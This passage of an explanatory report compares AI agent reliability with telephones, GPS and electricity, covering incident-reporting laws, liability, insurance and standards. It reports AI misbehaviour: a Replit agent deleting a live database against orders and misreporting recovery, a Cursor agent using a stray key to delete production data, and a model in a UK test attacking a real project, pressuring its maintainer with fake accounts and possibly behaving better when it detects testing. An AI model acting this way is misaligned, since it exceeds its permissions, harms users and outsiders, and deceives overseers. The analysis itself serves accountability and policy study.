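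SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one through the developer losing control of a model and the other through unauthorized access to it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

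Under these laws, nobody would have to report that the household-supplies agent had ordered the wrong filter, even if it had done so 10,000 times. The telephone rules also have a threshold, but it adds up small losses across many users. A 30-minute outage is a minor nuisance for one household, but the provider must report it to the FCC if it affects 30,000 of them. None of the AI laws has an equivalent for common, minor failures.

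The public will also see little of what companies do report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but it prevents outsiders from studying the reports as Kuhn studied the early telephone reports.

### What the voluntary databases contain

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group the submissions, mostly news articles, into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

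In a typical case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it not to make any changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for restoring data. The case is useful to other companies because both the missing safeguard and the remedy are known.

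The databases are useful for finding examples like this one but are a poor source of statistics, because they contain what journalists and submitters found interesting. Lemkin had a large online following and posted about the incident as it happened. Someone who lost data without publicizing it, or whose agent got an order wrong, would probably not appear in them.

### The July 2026 test incident

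In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. During the test, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

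The investigators could rerun the event, which is impossible after a blackout, and they did so many times with small changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce how often it attacked. Yet when the investigators asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So neither mistaking a real target for a simulated one nor being unable to recognize harm fully explains the attacks.

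Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The replays can't fully show whether these models are safer or only behave better when they recognize a test.

Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both accounts are more informative than anything the reporting laws would have produced. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outsider, not its developer. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers consider such testing exempt from the EU's AI Act as research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission nevertheless plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

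These disclosures are valuable, but the organizations that made them were also involved in the incidents. The institute had set up the test it later investigated, and Anthropic had built the model. A task force from two governments investigated the 2003 blackout, and an independent reviewer examined the Optus outage. AI incidents have no permanent independent investigator, although the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do part of that job.

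### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

The GPS auditors could calculate a failure rate because they knew that four failures had happened in 209,271 satellite-hours. AI incident databases have only the first of these numbers. Suppose people give an agent n tasks, it fails at a share p of them, and a share r of the failures ends up in a database. The number of reports is then about

n × p × r.

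Nobody can work out p from the number of reports without knowing n and r, and both vary enormously.

An agent's failure rate can fall even as reports of its failures rise. If reports rise from 20 to 100 in a year while tasks grow from 1 million to 10 million, and users report the same share of failures in both years, the failure rate has halved. Usage could realistically grow this fast, given how quickly tool calls through the Model Context Protocol increased in 2026.

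Differences in r can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose each handles a million orders. The first gets 25,000 wrong, and users report 1 in 1,000 of those, for a total of 25 reports. The second gets 5,000 wrong, but its users are more vocal and report 1 in 100, for a total of 50. A buyer who compared the reports would choose the agent that fails five times as often. For silent failures r may be close to zero, so the failures that matter most to someone who doesn't check are also the most likely to go unreported.

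Replays don't solve this problem either. The UK investigators could measure how often Claude Mythos 5 attacked in one scenario, but not how often real users put an agent in a similar situation.

The companies that run agents already have much of the missing information. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September that year. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. All three percentages describe the same bug, so how serious it looks depends on the measure, as with blocked calls and customer-minutes.

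Anthropic's tests hadn't detected the problem, and it took weeks of user complaints to track down. According to the postmortem, this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Anthropic could later count the misdirected requests from its server logs, but it couldn't count the wrong answers this way because no log records whether an answer was right.

For narrow jobs, somebody else often has that record. Shops know how many of an agent's orders customers sent back because the item was wrong. If the supplier of the household-supplies agent published how many orders each version placed, and the shops published the returns, users could estimate p without relying on news coverage or the agent's own reports. Returns would miss the customers who kept a wrong filter because sending it back was too much trouble, but a survey of a few hundred buyers could show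 how many did so.

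## Deciding who pays for a failure

Records of returned orders could show how often an agent fails, but somebody still has to pay for the failures. Many people expect the threat of lawsuits to make AI agents reliable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. That threat probably did little to make the older systems reliable, because the US government is very hard to sue over GPS, and American telephone and power companies usually owe customers little or nothing for an outage. Makers of electrical appliances face much more liability.

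Liability can compensate people who have been harmed and give companies a reason to prevent harm. A company that pays only a tenth of a loss has a financial reason to take only the precautions that a loss a tenth as large would justify.

### Suing the United States over GPS

Someone harmed by a bad GPS signal has no contract with the US government, which gives the signal away without knowing who uses it. That leaves a tort claim, which is a claim for a wrong such as negligence and doesn't require a contract. The main obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Gabriel (2011), in *The Global Positioning System*, examines the laws that give this consent and finds the Federal Tort Claims Act the most promising.

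The Act lets people sue over negligence by federal employees if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. The claimant has to connect the harm to something a particular employee did or failed to do, so proving that GPS gave a wrong position isn't enough. Under the Act's discretionary-function exception, the government is immune for decisions that involve judgement about public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost, even if an employee abused that discretion.

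In 1992 the Air Force uploaded the wrong position for one satellite, which put receivers off by more than 300 metres (Ehrhart, 2000, *A Technological Dream Turned Legal Nightmare*). If a controller had skipped a step required by a written procedure, the exception wouldn't apply, because the controller had no choice to make. But if the controllers had followed every procedure, and the error had lasted for hours because the Air Force had decided not to pay for more monitoring stations, a court would probably treat that as a policy decision and dismiss the claim. Many of the decisions that determine how reliable GPS is, such as how many spare satellites to keep, are of this kind.

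The government doesn't win every such case. In 1955 the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a barge that ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse lamp go out. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, it had to take reasonable care. Gabriel thinks a ship's owner could make a similar argument about a GPS signal.

People outside the United States have even less chance. The Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Ehrhart and Gabriel both argued that a foreign victim might avoid this exclusion if the mistake happened at a control centre in America. But the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2004, after Ehrhart wrote and before Gabriel did. It held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, wherever the mistake was made.

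The other ways to claim compensation are limited. Foreigners and Americans can file claims with the military under two separate laws, but Gabriel puts the limit at $100,000, and neither law covers purely financial losses. A 1972 treaty makes countries pay for damage caused by their space objects, even without proof of fault, but only governments can claim under it, and it was probably meant for debris that falls to Earth, not for bad signals.

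No American court appears to have ordered the government to pay for a faulty GPS signal. Some countries hesitated to use GPS for air traffic without a treaty on liability, but GPS became the world standard without one. Liability therefore explains little of the signal's reliability. Companies that sell receivers and maps don't share the government's immunity, and Gabriel considers the legal case against them much stronger.

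### What telephone and electricity customers can recover

A telephone company's tariff sets its prices and limits what the company owes for mistakes. Once the regulator accepts the tariff, it binds every customer, including those who have never read it. The California Public Utilities Commission reviewed these limits in the late 1960s and heard from 34 members of the public about missing directory listings and faulty lines. Its *Decision No. 77406*, issued in June 1970, set limits that depended on how badly the company had behaved.

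| Cause of the failure | Most the company owes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The customer's charges for the affected period |
| Gross negligence, small company | $2,000 |
| Gross negligence, company with revenue above $1 million | $10,000 |
| Fraud, wilful misconduct or breaking the law | No limit in the tariff |

For ordinary negligence, a business that paid $30 a month and lost its line for three days would get $3. The commission's examiner thought this too little for the worst cases and imagined a farmer who reports a dead telephone while forest fires are burning nearby. The repair crew puts off the job until the next morning because it would interfere with their coffee break. That night the fire reaches the farm, the farmer can't call for help, and the house burns down. The farmer would have received only a credit on the telephone bill under the old rules. Under the new ones, a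 large company could owe up to $10,000, which might still be much less than the house was worth.

The courts enforced these limits. Mona Waters, an estate agent, sued Pacific Telephone for $750,000 over calls that didn't connect, poor maintenance and phones removed without permission. The Supreme Court of California, in *Waters v. Pacific Telephone Co* (1974), ruled against her six to one. The majority reasoned that the commission had set telephone prices assuming that companies would owe only a credit, so a large award would undermine its policy. Justice Mosk objected that the commission had no power to override a state law that made utilities liable for "all loss" they caused by acting unlawfully. Waters received nothing, because she had given up her claim to the credit.

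Power companies have similar protection. After the New York blackout of July 1977, William Lee won a small claim against his utility, Consolidated Edison, for damaged property. The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Term, reversed the judgment in *Lee v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York* (1978). The utility's tariff excluded liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence, and the court held that the tariff had the force of law. The court added that greater liability would inevitably raise the price of electricity.

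A grocery chain won its suit over the same blackout because it persuaded a jury that the utility had been grossly negligent. New York's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 1981). Gross negligence there means failing to take even slight care, which is hard to prove.

People who weren't the utility's customers could lose in court even when the utility had been grossly negligent. A 77-year-old man fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building during the blackout. He bought the electricity for his apartment, but his landlord bought it for the stairs. The court ruled in 1985 that the utility owed him no duty on the stairs. The court's aim was to protect the utility from what a later decision on FindLaw calls "crushing exposure to liability".

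### What the maker of a faulty appliance owes

The law treats the maker of a faulty toaster very differently from the company that supplies its electricity. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California ruled for William Greenman, whose home power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his head. It held that a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the victim can't prove negligence. Most American states adopted similar rules, known as strict liability, and European countries have had them since a 1985 directive. The victim doesn't have to be the buyer, and a manufacturer generally can't use its terms of sale to avoid paying.

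This gives makers of plugs, switches and appliances a strong reason to prevent shocks and fires. They also need insurance, and insurers helped start independent electrical testing in the 1890s. The effect of liability is hard to separate from that of codes and certification, but liability probably did more for these products than for the power supply.

European law can also make an electricity company liable for supplying defective electricity, because the 1985 directive counts electricity as a product. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court held a local network operator liable after excessive voltage ruined a household's appliances. An outage wouldn't normally qualify, since a missing supply isn't a defective product. This division makes sense for users who don't check their supply, because they soon notice an outage but can't see that the voltage is too high.

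### Whether damage caps make a service worse

In 1970 the California commission accepted that the risk of paying damages for gross negligence would push companies to adopt procedures to prevent serious errors. But it expected that removing the cap for ordinary negligence would do little or nothing to improve service.

A telephone company later undercut that conclusion. When the commission reconsidered the caps in the early 2000s, one of the largest local carriers wrote that without them "there would be an economic incentive to provide a higher quality of service". The California Public Utilities Commission's *Limitation of Liability* cites this as an admission, although the carrier was making a different point, about customers who could lose a lot in an outage and could afford to sue. Without the caps, companies might therefore have improved service for banks and hospitals first and for households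 much later, if at all.

The best argument for caps is that customers' losses vary enormously, and the company can't tell whose are large. Suppose a telephone exchange has 1,000 customers and fails for one day a year. The outage costs one trading firm $50,000 and every other customer $10. If the company had to cover every loss, it would owe about $60,000 a year and would have to charge each customer an extra $60, though nearly all of them would recover only $10. With a cap, the trading firm can buy a second line from another exchange for much less than $50,000, and everyone else keeps the lower price.

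This argument assumes that the firm knows it is at risk and can buy a backup, and that someone other than the courts makes the company maintain its equipment. Regulators do this for telephones and electricity by setting standards, investigating outages and imposing fines. Competition weakens the case for caps, as the commission noted in its later review, because companies that set their own prices don't have to pass on the savings.

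The commission judged the service generally reliable because Pacific Telephone had received 422,386 trouble reports in a month with more than 1.2 billion calls. This 1970 evidence shows that service can be good when liability is capped, but it can't show whether service would have been better without the cap. At least four other states allowed unlimited damages for gross negligence at the time. Comparing outages in those states with outages in California would have been much more useful, but the commission didn't cite such a comparison.

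Since 2019, large British landline and broadband companies that joined a voluntary scheme have paid customers a fixed amount, initially £8, for each day a repair is late. Customers don't have to prove negligence or the size of their loss. The payments give the company a reason to hurry, and it can predict their cost. The supplier of an agent that orders household goods could likewise pay a fixed amount for every wrong order.

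### What courts have decided about chatbots and agents

Courts have so far mostly rejected companies' attempts to blame their software. In 1972 an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had renewed by mistake. The best-known recent case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

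In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

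The decision is a limited precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings don't bind courts. The chatbot gave wrong information but took no action. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff but never produced the relevant text, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-written clause would have protected the airline.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". If other courts rule the same way, a company that presents answers as reliable may not be able to leave the work of checking them to the public.

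A supplier whose software makes decisions for businesses may also face claims from those businesses and from the people the decisions affect. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be legally responsible as the employers' agent. In 2025 a judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, but the parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

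Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors. These positions rule out blaming the agent, but they don't settle which company should pay. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described that question as wide open.

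### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has updated its 1985 product liability rules to cover software, including AI. The revised directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026.

A company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as its manufacturer. It must pay for the harm a defect causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It also remains responsible for defects that arise later, while it still controls the product, including those caused by a bad update or a missing security update. This matters for agents because their suppliers change them often. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that courts may also presume a defect if one seems likely but is too technically difficult for the victim to prove.

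The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the most likely result of a mistake by an agent that shops or makes payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with an October warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

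Suppose the household-supplies agent orders a $40 water filter that doesn't fit, and the user installs it anyway. The user couldn't recover the $40 under the directive. If the filter leaked and ruined the ceiling of the apartment below, the neighbour might have a claim against the agent's supplier, but would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. No court has decided how many wrong orders make an agent defective. A published failure limit would give judges something to compare the agent's record with.

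Each country must write the directive into its own law, and many are late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's bill was among the most advanced, and Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't sue a company under the directive itself.

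In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have helped with some of the harms that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

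The European Parliament argued over reviving AI liability rules in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly covers what companies must do before and after they sell a system, and it gives an injured person no general right to compensation.

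### Bills and gaps in the United States

American victims mostly have to rely on negligence law, which may not be enough when an agent still fails sometimes after its developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer has taken enough care once any further precaution would cost more than it saves. If the agent then causes a $50,000 loss, the victim bears it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay, even though it had no worthwhile way to prevent the loss.

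Criminal law also has a gap. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to break in. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would assign liability differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This stricter rule, known as strict liability, would protect victims better, but it could make developers pay for harm that a careless business customer was in a better position to prevent.

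### What providers and insurers exclude

AI companies limit their liability by contract, much as telephone companies do through tariffs. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's set the cap at $100 or six months' payments, and Google's general American terms set it at $200 or 12 months' payments. AI companies also typically exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data. Business contracts are often similar, with a cap of about a year's fees, although large customers can negotiate.

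Consumer protection law can override some of these liability limits, especially in Europe. A contract also can't take away the rights of an injured stranger who never agreed to it. The main difference from a telephone tariff is that no regulator has approved the liability cap, checked that it lowers the price, or set a minimum quality of service in exchange.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend many business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. But they haven't made a comparable general promise to pay when an agent does the wrong thing.

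Some insurers are moving away from covering AI, so a business's insurance may not fill the gap. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any claim connected with AI under several kinds of professional and management cover. AIG and Great American also asked regulators in 2025 for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

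Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, backed by insurers including Chaucer. Armilla tests a system before insuring it and pays if performance later falls well below the tested level. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 percent in testing to 85 percent could qualify, but the 5 percent of errors expected from the start would not. AIUC insures agents that it has certified.

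Insurers worry most about many customers losing money at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will nearly always pay between $0.7 million and $1.3 million, which is easy to plan for. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a faulty model update that hits every customer at once, on average once a century. The expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $100 million in the year it happens. A small insurer could go bankrupt, and its customers would find out only then that it couldn't pay their claims.

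### Following one loss

Brinsa describes an accident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a login. It found a digital key for the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database.

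To see who would pay for a loss like this, suppose restoring the data costs PocketOS $20,000. Ten rental companies lose $8,000 each in bookings, and a total of 100 of their customers find no car when they arrive and spend $100 each on other transport. The total loss is $110,000. PocketOS pays $6,000 a year for the agent, and each rental company pays PocketOS $3,000 a year. Every contract caps damages at a year's fees, every claim succeeds up to its cap, and the rental companies reimburse their customers in full.

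| Party | Own loss | Pays to others | Receives | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cursor's maker, the agent supplier | $0 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| PocketOS, the deploying business | $20,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 |
| Rental companies, the users | $80,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Stranded customers, the third parties | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

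The companies that built the agent and its model pay about 5 percent of the loss, and in practice they might pay nothing. Their terms may exclude liability for lost data, and they could argue that PocketOS was careless to leave a powerful key where the agent could find it. PocketOS has no contract with Anthropic in this example, and American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The new European directive wouldn't help either, since it doesn't cover business data. PocketOS might recover some of its $44,000 from its insurer, unless the policy has one of the new exclusions.

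The result would be different if someone were hurt. Suppose the database also held repair records, and a rental company that had lost them sent out a car with bad brakes, and the car hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian hasn't agreed to anyone's terms, so none of the caps would apply. The rental company would be the obvious defendant. In Europe the pedestrian could also try to show that the agent was defective. If that succeeded, the agent's supplier would have to pay even without proof of negligence.

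In the purely financial case, the caps also affect who has a reason to prevent the next accident. Suppose requiring a person's approval before any deletion would cut the yearly chance of this loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. For each business like PocketOS, this would save all the parties a combined $1,100 a year. Cursor's maker would save only $60 in damages, so its main reason to add the safeguard would be to avoid losing customers. PocketOS would save $440 and could get much of the same protection by restricting the key. The rental companies would save the most, $600 between them, but they have no control over the agent and may not know that PocketOS uses one.

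## How much of the reliability came from standards

Telephones, GPS and electricity all had standards, and all three became reliable enough to ignore. But they also had decades to improve, plenty of spare equipment, and owners who faced little competition or could spend public money. If those advantages explain most of their reliability, AI companies could adopt similar standards and still produce unreliable agents.

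### Reliability often came before the standard

The Bell System set itself a target of no more than two hours' downtime in 40 years. The US government didn't make telephone companies report outages until 1992, so compulsory reporting can't explain why Bell's switches were so reliable. Experience explains some of it. *No. 4 ESS* (1981), a Bell Labs paper on a long-distance switch that entered service in 1976, reports that performance kept improving as the system matured, even as the exchanges grew and their hardware and software changed.

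GPS also performed better than its published standard required. According to Inside GNSS, at the start of 2020 the ranging error across all satellites was below about 1 metre 95 percent of the time. The standard published that April allowed 2 metres. The worst satellite had an error of about 2.5 metres, against a limit of 7. Better clocks on newer satellites and better ground control account for much of the progress.

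Civilian users gained even more from a political decision that no performance standard had required. The US military used to add a random error to the civilian signal so that enemies couldn't use its full accuracy. Weeden writes that the Clinton administration decided in 1996 to end this within ten years, and that the Department of Defense stopped in May 2000. Civilian positions became roughly ten times as accurate overnight.

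The targets still had some effect. Bell set downtime allowances for the parts of a switch, so each design team knew how reliable its part had to be. The US government judges the GPS programme and its staff by whether the satellites meet the published limits.

Publishing a limit also lets other people rely on it in their designs. Designers of a planned aircraft safety check had assumed they would need satellites from at least two countries, in case one country's satellites all failed together. According to Inside GNSS, the 2020 limit on such failures could let them use GPS alone for some purposes, provided they trust the commitment. Publishing the limit made the satellites' reliability more useful without improving the satellites themselves. People who want to stop checking need failures to be rare and need a good reason to believe they are, and the GPS standard did more to provide that reason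 than to make failures rare.

### Monopoly, public money and simple jobs

The Bell System designed, built and operated most of its own equipment, so the company that received complaints could also fix the design. Its regulators set prices that allowed it a return on the capital it invested. AEI, an American think tank, explains that this kind of regulation gives a power company a reason to offer higher quality when that takes more capital. The same incentive would have favoured installing duplicate telephone switches.

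*Network Security and Reliability* (Noll, 1992) describes AT&T's spare equipment. Its signalling switches worked in pairs, each at no more than half its capacity, so either could take over the other's work. Three physically separate routes carried calls across the country. If a cable failed, software started to restore its circuits in under a minute.

Noll also cited a 1989 warning from the National Research Council that competition would put reliability at greater risk. By then, several companies shared responsibility for a network AT&T had once controlled. But the outage reports for 1992 to 1994 imply that the average line still worked about 99.99 percent of the time, a decade after the Bell System broke up. The network evidently didn't need a monopoly to stay reliable, though a monopoly may have helped build it that way.

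Public money paid for GPS's free signal and for about seven satellites beyond the 24 needed to fill its basic positions. The funding also came with military priorities. Weeden points out that the Department of Defense wanted to be able to deny GPS to enemies, which gave it less reason to protect the civilian signals against deliberate attack. This helps explain why civilian GPS is accurate but easy to spoof.

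All three systems also do simple jobs. A satellite broadcasts the time and its position, an exchange connects two lines, and a socket supplies one voltage. Each system repeats the same job millions of times, so engineers could count the failures and look for their causes.

These advantages came together, so the histories of GPS, telephones and electricity can't show how much each advantage contributed. Cases where little changed except a rule are more informative.

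### A rule for hair dryers

A hair dryer that falls into a bath can electrocute the bather, even when the switch is off. From October 1987, UL's voluntary standard required new dryers to protect against this with the switch off, and from January 1991 with the switch in either position. Manufacturers responded with the bulky plug that American hair dryers still have, which cuts the power when it detects leaking current or water inside the dryer.

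Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had expected the standard to halve the number of deaths. It reduced deaths by much more than that, according to the commission documents presented in *Substantial Product Hazard List* (Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer, 2010).

| Period | Reported deaths a year from hair dryers in water |
|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | About 16 |
| 1987–1990 | About 10 |
| 1991–1997 | About 2 |
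| 1998–2007 | Less than 1 |

Public campaigns in the early and mid-1980s also warned people not to use hair dryers near water, and more bathrooms had ground-fault interrupters. But electrocutions from all consumer products fell by only 36 percent between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, while hair dryer deaths fell by more than 90 percent.

*The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) tried to isolate the standard's effect by comparing death rates before and after the change, controlling for the number of hair dryers in use and of homes with interrupters. It estimated that the standard cut the death rate by 96.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 90.8 to 98.8) and prevented about 280 deaths by 2007. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number of prevented deaths. At 16 deaths a year, 336 people would have died in those 21 years, and about 60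 did.

The study had no comparison group of new dryers without the protection, and its two controls don't account for the public warnings. But warnings from the early 1980s can't easily explain a decline that continued through the 1990s. A standard can explain it because hair dryers last four to seven years and people replaced the old ones gradually.

Dryers became safer after the standard required protection. Interrupters had existed for years, but the standard got similar protection into nearly every new dryer without a legal mandate. Falvey and colleagues estimate that well over 95 percent of dryers sold complied. The government made the protection compulsory only in 2011, and it first had to find that the voluntary standard worked and that manufacturers largely followed it (Federal Register, 2011).

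The evidence for household interrupters is weaker. ESFI's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)* reports that as many as 43 million American homes, roughly a third, may lack them. If the risk without interrupters were the same in every home, even perfect interrupters in the other homes could have prevented only about two-thirds of the deaths, which is less than the actual decline in deaths from consumer products.

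Figures from the CPSC also suggest that other causes mattered. Between 1991 and 2001, electrocutions from consumer products fell from 250 to 180 a year, or 28 percent. All other electrocutions fell from 380 to 231, or 39 percent. If household protection had been the main cause of the overall decline, deaths from consumer products should have fallen faster than the rest.

### Fines for trees near power lines

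The American grid standards that became mandatory in June 2007 grew out of decades of the industry's own guides and policies, according to NERC's *Milestones*, so making them mandatory was a fairly good test of enforcement. Tree contacts with power lines are a good place to look for an effect, because they helped cause the 2003 blackout and NERC counted them before and after the change.

NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report Third Quarter 2009* (2009) records 7 outages in 2004 caused by trees growing into lines of 230 kilovolts or more, then 15, 9, 15 and 11 in the next four years, and 3 in the first nine months of 2009. From July 2009 to June 2010 there were none, according to NERC's *Industry Advisory On the Need for Rigorous Vegetation Management* (2010). At the earlier average of about 11 a year, the chance of a year without one would be less than 1 in 10,000. But the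 improvement took two years to appear and wasn't complete. NERC issued the advisory because trees had grown too close to three more lines within a short time.

Utilities might have trimmed more trees after 2003 even without the threat of fines. Outages caused by trees falling onto a line from outside the utility's corridor provide a rough comparison, because they don't violate the standard. There were 15 in the first nine months of 2009, and *Enforcement Explained* (Reisinger, 2025) reports about 28 a year since 2020. These outages show no sign of falling, while those that could lead to a fine fell sharply.

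This comparison suggests that enforcement worked but doesn't prove it. Storms bring down many of the trees outside the corridor, where utilities have less control. Utilities also report the outages themselves, so the threat of a fine gives them a reason to blame a tree outside the corridor.

Even if enforcement worked, it addressed only a small part of the problem, since most interruptions start in local networks that these standards don't cover. *Vegetation Management*, by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules, notes that most tree outages in its region happen on lines of 100 to 199 kilovolts. The standard mainly covers lines of 200 kilovolts and above. The energy lawyer Huntoon argues that mandatory standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability" because they can prevent relatively few outages.

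Counts of violations don't show how much of the reliability came from standards. Wiseman and Sullivan, in *NERC's Reliability Assurance Initiative*, report that NERC confirmed 5,115 violations between 2007 and 2012 and judged that 1.6 percent of them, or about 80, had seriously affected reliability. The rest could have been pointless paperwork or problems that inspectors caught early. *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System* (McAllister and Dawson, 2010) is more favourable to the standards, reporting that no comparable blackout had happened while a company was fully complying with them. But large blackouts are rare, and investigators can usually find some violation after one.

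### Similar standards, different results

Equipment standards can make a socket safe without ensuring that it has power. Many countries use the same international standards for electrical equipment, but the reliability of their supplies varies widely. South Africa adopted a version of the universal plug, yet in 2023 its state power company cut customers off in rotation on most days because too many power stations had broken down.

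Reliability also varies within a country, where equipment and national rules are similar. Meyrick & Associates (2013), consultants to the regulator in Queensland, Australia, cite a comparison from 2000 of the state's two electricity distributors with others in the country. Both had considerably longer and more frequent interruptions, even though the comparison matched the rural distributor with rural ones and the urban distributor with urban ones. Weather and line length could explain some of the gap, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests that reliability depends a lot on things other than shared equipment standards.

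Italy's regulator sets a limit on the average minutes of interruption in each electricity district. The limit tightens every year until districts of similar population density reach the same level. For each minute above the limit, the distributor pays 18 cents per kilowatt of average household demand and 36 cents per kilowatt of other demand, and it earns the same amount for each minute below. In a district with 10,000 kilowatts of each, exceeding the limit by ten minutes costs the distributor €54,000. The prices come from a survey of what customers would pay to avoid interruptions.

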